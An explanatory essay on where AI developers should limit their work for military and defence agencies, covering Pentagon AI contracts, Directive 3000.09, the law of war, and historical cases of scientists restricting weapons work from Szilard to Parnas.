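# Where to Draw Lines on AI Developers' Work for Military and Defence Agencies

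## What defence agencies ask of AI developers, and what a limit consists of

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They now supply those models to armed forces and intelligence agencies, above all to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Developers refuse some uses, and a use that a developer says it will not permit for any customer is called a red line. People disagree about where these lines belong and whether a private company should draw them at all. The best-known dispute is between Anthropic and the Pentagon and began in 2025, but physicists were having the same argument in 1939, before AI existed.

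To follow it, the reader needs to know what the agencies want, what a refusal involves in practice, and which rules already bind the armed forces, whether or not a supplier adds its own.

### Ten kinds of work

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with the four companies above to cover business systems, intelligence and warfighting.

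Office tools and logistics are among the least contentious uses. The Pentagon is trying out AI to manage how it classifies and declassifies documents (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026), and its new rules for writing software with AI help took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). In safety testing, government specialists and a developer attack a model to find out what dangerous help it will give. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint exercises like these. Cyber defence also involves looking for weaknesses. For example, a model might read the code behind a military payroll system and point out a flaw an intruder could use.

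In intelligence analysis, a model sorts and interprets information. It might translate a month of intercepted radio traffic so that an analyst can read the fifty messages that matter. In offensive cyber operations, a model uses the same skills as a cyber defender to attack, for example by finding a flaw in a foreign air-defence network and writing code that disables the radar. In operational planning, a staff officer might ask a model for several ways to get a brigade across a river, with fuel, timings and the enemy's likely response. A decision-support system is software that proposes options, assessments or targets to a person who then decides. Much of the difficulty in later debates comes from how little that person can end up deciding.

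Target identification, in which software might mark a shape in drone footage as a tank, is a step closer to the use of force. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, included target recognition among the projects it surveyed for a report of October 2026, as Eisner noted in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A model that controls weapons flies the drone and may also choose when to fire. The Pentagon is assembling an Autonomous Warfare Command to put its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets initial operations for 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

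Nuclear command covers warning of an attack, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and transmitting the orders. A model could, for example, summarise satellite and radar warnings for a president who has minutes to decide.

Domestic surveillance differs from the other uses in that it requires no weapon. A model combines location records, purchases and social-media posts into files on residents whom no one suspects of a crime. On a large scale, this is mass domestic surveillance. Trump's memorandum ruled out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but not monitoring that the law permits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

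### Why a general-purpose model makes the line hard to hold

A frontier developer cannot rule out a military use by declining to build a product for it, as a company that objects to missiles can, because one model can do or help with all ten kinds of work and already has the skills when it is delivered. This is an extreme form of dual use (the property of serving peaceful and harmful ends alike). Finding a flaw in a program is the same act whether the user means to patch it or exploit it. Summarising drone reports is intelligence analysis, but it becomes part of targeting if the summary ends with a list of buildings that a commander then strikes.

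The purpose of a request is harder to tell when it reaches the model through a larger data platform. CDAO provides models through chat windows, but it also embeds them in platforms such as Advana, which the Pentagon uses for analytics, and the Maven Smart System, which brings battlefield data together. Inside such a platform, the model may receive only an instruction to rank forty rows of a table, and the request may not show whether those rows list spare parts or people.

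Governments also depend on AI developers. Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" a technology it did not design. A government in that position will want assurance that the supplier cannot stop providing the technology.

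### The four parts of a limit

Suppose a developer announces that it will not support mass domestic surveillance. The announcement names the refused use, but people could still disagree about whether it covers records that an agency buys from a data broker, or foreigners living in the country.

A developer's refusal to allow a use binds no one unless it is written into the usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a customer may and may not do with the model. The Pentagon has been pushing instead for an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the government use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to make vendors accept this clause, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

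The technical controls, or safety stack, consist of the model's training to refuse, filters that block requests or answers, and monitoring of use. Their strength depends on where the model runs. All of them can operate on the developer's own servers. In a classified deployment, on secret government networks, the developer may see little or nothing of how the model is used. In an edge deployment, on a device in the field such as a drone, there may be no connection, so the controls that remain are mostly those the developer trained into the model beforehand.

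In his memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order plainly rules out a remote off-switch, but its full scope is unclear. On a strict reading, training a model to decline certain requests might also count as "preventing use", though an agency that accepted those refusals when it signed the contract would have known of them and approved. Companies that repeatedly violate the policy face termination of their contracts, though waivers of up to a year are available.

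The government and developers each have a serious argument, and neither refutes the other. The government reasons that soldiers may be relying on a system when its supplier changes its mind, and that authority over force in a democracy runs from voters through elected and appointed civilians to commanders, with no place for a company's management. Developers can answer that they may know better than the customer where a model fails, and that the law may permit things its drafters never imagined a machine could do easily.

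The last part of a limit is who can see whether it is kept, and little information about this is public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying that the department could not comment on its autonomy review of any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Official inspectors can find out more. In the Accountability Office report that Eisner covered, officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, a gap that outsiders have little chance of spotting.

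### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon wrote the main American rules on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the first version in November 2012, and the text in public circulation is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive neither bans killer robots nor requires a human to approve every shot, though people often describe it in those ways. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

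The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a person can override still counts as autonomous if it would otherwise do this alone. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritise targets, and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the target or group. A missile that an operator sends at a particular column of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to look for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific target group.

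Under this scheme, two weapons with identical software can fall on different sides of the line because the Pentagon intends to use them differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions should be updated because no one can agree on what the term means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently covers only weapon systems, so a program that draws up target lists at headquarters may well fall outside it.

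The most quoted requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for retaining this ambiguity from 2012 instead of clarifying it. The surrounding provisions make the phrase somewhat more specific. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy trying to fool it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off. A weapon can meet all these requirements even if the person who decides to launch it and sets its boundaries never sees the individual target.

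Autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or environment requires both reviews again, so weapons built on models that developers replace every few months could need repeated approval.

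Four classes escape this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels by striking materiel, such as incoming missiles, in sudden or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel;
- systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, jamming for instance.

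In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. As written, the waiver covers that review and its checklist. The duties to test the weapon and to carry out a legal review are in other sections and appear to still apply.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, which the Pentagon governs through other policies, as an official explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, the police or border agencies.

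It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December 2026 there is no reliable public evidence that the Pentagon has issued the update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June, worried that a rushed rewrite might shorten testing or limit human judgment. The Arms Control Association reported that the House version of the annual defence bill left most of the detail to the Pentagon, while a Senate committee wanted firmer rules.

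### The law of war

The directive requires commanders to obey the law of war but does not set out its rules. Three of those rules matter most here. Distinction allows forces to attack combatants and military objectives, but not to target civilians unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the strike if the facts change.

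Applying these three rules takes judgment. "Excessive" has no numerical threshold, and the answer depends on what the attacker knew at the time. The rules also barely cover what happens after a strike, so a strike that satisfies all three can still lead to a larger war. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not, such as the use of heavier weapons, attacks on new kinds of target, or the entry of another country. It often happens when one side takes a step it considers modest and the other mistakes it for the start of a major attack.

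### Five tests

Neither the directive nor the law of war ranks the ten kinds of work by how much they should worry a developer. Five questions, which come from no statute or treaty, give a way of doing so:

1. How grave is the harm if the model is wrong, or if someone misuses it?
2. Does a person have the time and the information to check the output before acting on it?
3. Can anyone undo the harm afterwards?
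4. Can anyone other than the user see what the user is doing with the model?
5. Would a rival state read the work as a threat, and perhaps act on that reading?

The question about checking is easy to underrate because a person's presence can be mistaken for a check. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. He authorised fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never take them over, at least in close ground combat. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. The story also suggests that having a trained person present and in charge isn't a sufficient check, because Ramos still had no independent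 way of finding out that his information was wrong.

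## Scientists who built, limited or refused weapons work, 1939–1985

Between 1939 and 1985, scientists set four kinds of limit on weapons work. Nuclear physicists kept results secret so that an enemy could not use them. Some of the same people later accepted a weapon for one purpose and opposed it for another. Protesters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to where the work took place. The computer scientist David Parnas refused to help with a missile shield because he thought nobody could ever have good reason to trust it. Many colleagues who shared their worries stayed on, often arguing that only people inside a project can steer it. The records are now mostly open, so readers can check that claim against what happened.

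### Keeping the chain reaction secret, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worked out in 1933 how one might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron striking a nucleus freed two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus and free two more. After eighty doublings, about 10^24 nuclei would be reacting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, because secrecy seemed alien to science and they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

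News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939 and made the question practical. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought fission would probably release too few neutrons to keep a reaction going, and he dismissed the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the danger down, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst.

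On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was working on the same problem. He explained that fission might make bombs possible and that he might cable about withholding papers. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission does free neutrons.

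German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The Columbia physicists had already sent their neutron papers to the *Physical Review*, but Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and Edward Teller, asked the journal to delay them. The group then proposed that authors submit papers as usual, so that the date of receipt secured their claim to the discovery, while editors held off printing and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to Paris on 31 March. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted it would work.

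Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". Weart reconstructed his reasons from the team's later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He expected industrial power long before any bomb, and being first to publish would help him raise money for it. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia faculty. He thought that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. The news agency Science Service further damaged the proposed pact by wrongly reporting that a group in Washington had already found the neutrons that mattered. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, probably referring to the same Washington work.

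On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission frees three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). By publishing its results, a single laboratory had undone an arrangement that most of the relevant people had accepted. Many physicists now took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Both governments then supported research on fission.

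The second attempt at secrecy worked. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and that spring he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows a reactor's neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result quiet after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the war. That caution seems right, since the German project was also short of money and priority.

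In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned these private favours into a system. He used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising that they would eventually be published under their original dates. Within weeks the system had stopped the open publication of sensitive American fission research. The government took no part, though an admiral had suggested in April that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Breit had an easier task than Szilard because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors and, with France collapsing, hardly anyone needed persuading that the danger was real.

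### What the atomic bomb was for, 1944–1945

Once the United States was building the bomb, physicists began to disagree about its purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project so that Hitler would not be the only one with such a weapon. He was shaken in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, Rotblat wrote that "the whole purpose" of his being there had gone. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

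Rotblat's departure changed his own life more than the project. He moved into medical physics and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament. At Los Alamos he had no chance to persuade anyone. When James Chadwick, who led the British team, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the chief of intelligence showed Chadwick a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The chief later conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

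Rotblat thought that most of the scientists who stayed had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide on the bomb's use. Of the minority who had scruples, many wanted to see whether the theory was right and planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others accepted that it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. By the time of the test, on 16 July 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic questions, had already recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It made that recommendation on 1 June.

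Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to have that recommendation reconsidered. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued from the prospect of a postwar arms race that early use on Japan would be a mistake, whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust any agreement depended on. If they could not, a race was coming, and the United States should want it to start as late as possible, after it had built a larger lead. If agreement was possible, the scientists preferred to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

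The Franck Report predicted that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. The report also acknowledged a weakness in its case, which was that without a demonstration, Congress might not fund further work and leaks might start the arms race anyway. Army censors later inked out one entire sentence, which Wellerstein (2012) recovered from the original in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. It expressed the fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

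James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town, and historians do not know whether Stimson read it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like.

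Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then answered on behalf of the scientists whom the government consulted. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also denied that scientists had any special competence in political or military questions. This is an early version of the argument that elected governments should decide how to use weapons, made by people who had helped to design one. Their denial seems inconsistent with the advice they gave in the same two pages on what to tell Russia, France and China.

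Szilard tried again with a petition asking the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. This draft, dated 3 July, drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to a note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, and he softened it to attract more. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), opposed atomic attacks unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. It had 70 signatures in Chicago, including Szilard's; accounts that give 69 probably leave him out. A separate sheet at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, gathered 67. Of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson appear on the Chicago list.

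Groves insisted that the petition to Harry Truman go through official channels. It passed from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant in Stimson's office filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the same museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Most workers at the other sites could not have signed it because Groves's security rules kept them from knowing that they were making a bomb.

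The Army did have a poll of scientists who knew about the bomb. In July 1945 Farrington Daniels surveyed 150 of them at the Chicago laboratory on Compton's behalf. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that only 23 chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. The largest group, 69, wanted "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 39 wanted an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese observers, 16 wanted a public demonstration and no military use, and 3 wanted to keep the weapon secret and unused. The most popular option was vague, since it could mean either a harmless explosion over a bay or the destruction of one city before the rest.

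By July the scientists also had no work left to withhold, since they had designed the bomb and made the material, and the Army could drop it without them. Signing the petition was still risky. Gene Dannen, who transcribed it, found two lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. He concluded that officials had used the lists for retaliation, which is a reasonable inference.

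### The hydrogen bomb and the cost of advising against it, 1949–1954

Four years later, after the Soviet atomic test, the government did consult scientists before deciding whether to begin an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October and advised against the effort.

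The advisers still supported other weapons work. In the same report, they asked the AEC to study how to produce more bomb material and called for greater efforts to make atomic weapons available for battlefield use. They put the Super in a different class because its explosive power had no upper limit. Once the ignition worked, a designer could keep adding cheap deuterium. They gave it a better than even chance of success within five years but warned that only a real test could settle whether it would work.

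Six members signed the majority's annex: Oppenheimer, James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge and Oliver Buckley. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and to destroy 20 to 100 times the area. They argued that no military target was that large, so using the weapon would mean deciding to kill vast numbers of civilians, and it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that building the Super would not stop the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They concluded that the United States should set an example by never producing it.

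Fermi and I. I. Rabi, writing separately, used harsher moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted a less absolute commitment. They proposed that the president declare it wrong to begin such a programme and invite other nations to join a pledge not to begin one. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude "that we should not" go ahead. The report did not mention his letter.

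Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, made the opposing case. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he argued that the country must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", and that it was unwise to give up alone a weapon an enemy could be expected to have. The AEC told the president that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". On 31 January 1950 Truman directed it to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, he said this was part of his duty as commander-in-chief to see that the country could defend itself.

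The United States set off its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a true two-stage weapon three years later. The majority had said it was by no means certain that the Russians would have one within a decade, but they had one in about six years. We cannot know what would have happened if the United States had held back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, an unconditional American promise would have achieved little. His view is a weaker objection to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which sought a Soviet pledge and had a way to detect a violation.

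Oppenheimer was punished at least partly for his advice, though people still disagree about how much it mattered. The AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a three-man board heard his case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Time's *A Matter of Character* reported that the board found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt". The board worried that he had gone beyond his role as a scientific adviser and exerted "highly persuasive influence" on questions that were not purely technical. One member, Ward Evans, dissented and wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the hydrogen bomb's development.

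The commissioners then upheld the board's recommendation by four votes to one. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) insisted that neither it nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate, which is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote. The majority relied on the lies he admitted telling security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and on his continuing friendship with the man who had made it. It also cited Seaborg's letter against his testimony that the 1949 committee had been "surprisingly unanimous". These were real faults of conduct, but the officials who brought the charges had known about much of this for years and had kept him as an adviser.

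Commissioner Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission voted against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance, but he wrote in a separate opinion that a scientist with moral doubts "has a right to voice them" and that sincere opposition to a policy need not make anyone a security risk. At Los Alamos, 494 staff signed a petition supporting Oppenheimer, as Jaeggli (2022) recounts in *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*. Oppenheimer never regained his clearance. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in December 2022, fifty-five years after his death, because the process had been unfair.

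### A substitute for bombing, and a laboratory off campus, 1966–1973

During the Vietnam War, the Jason advisers offered the Pentagon a weapon they thought less bad than the one it was using. Jason is a group of academic scientists who have spent part of their summers on classified problems since 1960. In 1966 its members found that the bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Their study, which became public with the *Pentagon Papers* in 1971, proposed an electronic barrier across the supply routes instead.

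Aircraft would scatter microphones and vibration sensors along the jungle trails, together with tiny mines whose bang would give away anyone who stepped on them. Other aircraft would relay the signals to a computer centre, where analysts would identify what was moving and send planes to attack it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara adopted the plan that September. The Air Force ran its part of the system from a base in Thailand until early 1973, mostly against trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Analysts could not easily tell a convoy from a decoy, and the Air Force's count of destroyed trucks grew so large that American officials openly discounted it. Half a century later, Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, which also involved sorting sensor data for air strikes.

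Several of the scientists had hoped that the barrier would give McNamara a reason to stop bombing the North. He did grow more sceptical of the bombing, and their study seems to have contributed. The scientists had proposed the barrier as a substitute for the bombing, but the Pentagon was free to use both, and the bombing continued alongside the barrier for two more years. When President Johnson halted the bombing of the North in November 1968, the Air Force moved many of its sorties to Laos, where the sensors helped to direct them.

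At MIT, students and faculty argued over the university's own laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory, led by Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. On 4 March 1969, students and faculty stopped their research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. A faculty statement had called for research to shift from military technology to environmental and social problems, and the Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of the same campaign. Many protesters wanted the Instrumentation Laboratory converted to civilian work. Others held that a university should not house secret weapons projects, whatever their merits, because secrecy conflicts with open teaching.

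A review panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school, recommended in October 1969 that MIT keep its special laboratories but shift them towards civilian research. This was hard because most of the money came from the Pentagon and NASA, and few civilian sponsors wanted missile engineers. In 1970 MIT announced that it would separate from the laboratory that became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973. Draper went on to design guidance for the Trident missile. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did defence research.

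The limit on where the work could be done moved missile guidance out of the university but made almost no difference to the missiles. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT and a member of the Pounds panel, later recalled opposing the separation for this reason. He thought that people could at least see and challenge weapons work on campus. The same objection applies to a developer that hands its military business to a separate firm or leaves it to a reseller.

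### Parnas and software that nobody can test, 1985

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, did not object to defence work. He had advised the US Navy for years, including on flight software for an attack aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel that paid its members $1,000 a day to advise on the computing needs of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned on 28 June, soon after the panel's first meeting. His reasons, published that year in eight short essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, were almost entirely technical.

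Parnas began with the shield's purpose, which Reagan had said was to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". That required a government to trust the shield enough to give up its own missiles, so a shield that happened to work but that nobody could rely on would not serve this purpose. Parnas therefore only needed to show that nobody could justifiably be confident that the software would succeed, not prove that it would fail.

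Software is harder to trust than a bridge, which behaves continuously. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can infer that it will hold fifteen. A program moves between separate states, and one wrong symbol can make its behaviour in a neighbouring state completely different, so engineers can infer little from two successful tests about the case between them. No one can test every case, either. A program with a hundred independent yes-or-no variables has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and checking a billion every second would take about forty trillion years. Computer chips also have many states, but they repeat the same small circuits, which engineers can check one at a time. Large programs have much less repetition.

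In practice, Parnas went on, programmers make large programs dependable by releasing a version, watching it fail in use and repairing it, often for years. This would not work for the shield. Its designers could not know beforehand what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Its computers and their links would be under attack while they ran. Each calculation would have a fixed deadline, but the amount of calculation would depend on the attack. The battle would last perhaps thirty to ninety minutes, too short a time for anyone to find and fix an error. Nobody could test the shield realistically before a war, because that would take a full-scale nuclear attack.

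He then explained why the solutions others might suggest would not work. Better programming methods, some of which he had invented, reduce errors but do not remove the need for trials. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification could be wrong about the enemy, and nobody at the time could prove programs of nearly this size correct. Automatic programming still requires someone to state correctly what the program should do. Artificial intelligence, as he knew it in 1985, mostly consisted of rules of thumb that failed in unforeseen cases, which he thought made it less trustworthy than ordinary software. Spending more would not help, because the system could not be tested realistically.

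If the shield could not be trusted, the United States would keep its missiles anyway. The Soviet Union would have to assume that the shield might work and would build more missiles to overwhelm it, so the shield could speed up the arms race it was meant to end. Parnas also thought that a professional who knew this and still took the money would be deceiving the public.

The members who stayed became known as the Eastport Group, chaired by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California. In their December 1985 report, they agreed with critics that contractors had drawn up overcentralised designs in which one enormous program would run the battle, and that nobody could test such a program. But they argued that the shield did not need one, because small groups of satellites could each fight on their own with only loose coordination. Engineers could test one group thoroughly and infer how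 many would behave, much as Parnas allowed for the repeated circuits on a chip, and losing some groups would not disable the rest. The members also thought the defence did not have to be perfect, since stopping most missiles could still make an attacker hesitate.

Cohen and his fellow panel member Charles Seitz debated Parnas at MIT that October. Parnas replied that the groups would not be independent in the ways that mattered, because they would share targets, information and, above all, software, so the same mistake could affect all of them at once. Truly separate groups, he said, would waste shots on the same missiles. Other defenders of the programme pointed to the telephone network, a huge distributed system that rarely failed. But in January 1990 one faulty line of code spread failures through 114 identical AT&T switches for about nine hours, as each switch that recovered sent out messages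 that could crash its neighbours. This was the kind of shared failure Parnas had in mind, and it happened in a network that had been in daily use for years and that no enemy was trying to break.

Parnas had the better argument on whether anyone could trust a full shield. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, similarly judged in 1988 that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. The Eastport Group's argument was stronger for partial defences, which can be useful without being fully trusted, but they are a more modest goal than Reagan's. The government never built the full shield, more because of cost, unsolved problems with lasers and the end of the Cold War than because of software.

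Limits based on reliability have an advantage over the others, because even a general who cares nothing for a supplier's morals wants weapons that work. But someone who objects only that a system is unreliable has no objection left once it becomes reliable. The same problem arose in 2026, when developers made the reliability argument about language models.

### What insiders could change

Insiders had most influence while the government still needed something that only they could supply. Breit's committee could impose secrecy in 1940 because physicists held the results and edited the journals. By the time the Chicago scientists petitioned in 1945, they had already handed over their results. But acting early was not enough. The committee of 1949 advised against developing the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a working design, and Truman overruled it within about three months. No member had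 threatened to withhold anything, and other able physicists, including Teller, were eager to do the work. In the following years the government built more bomb plants and battlefield weapons, as the committee had also recommended, but it already wanted those.

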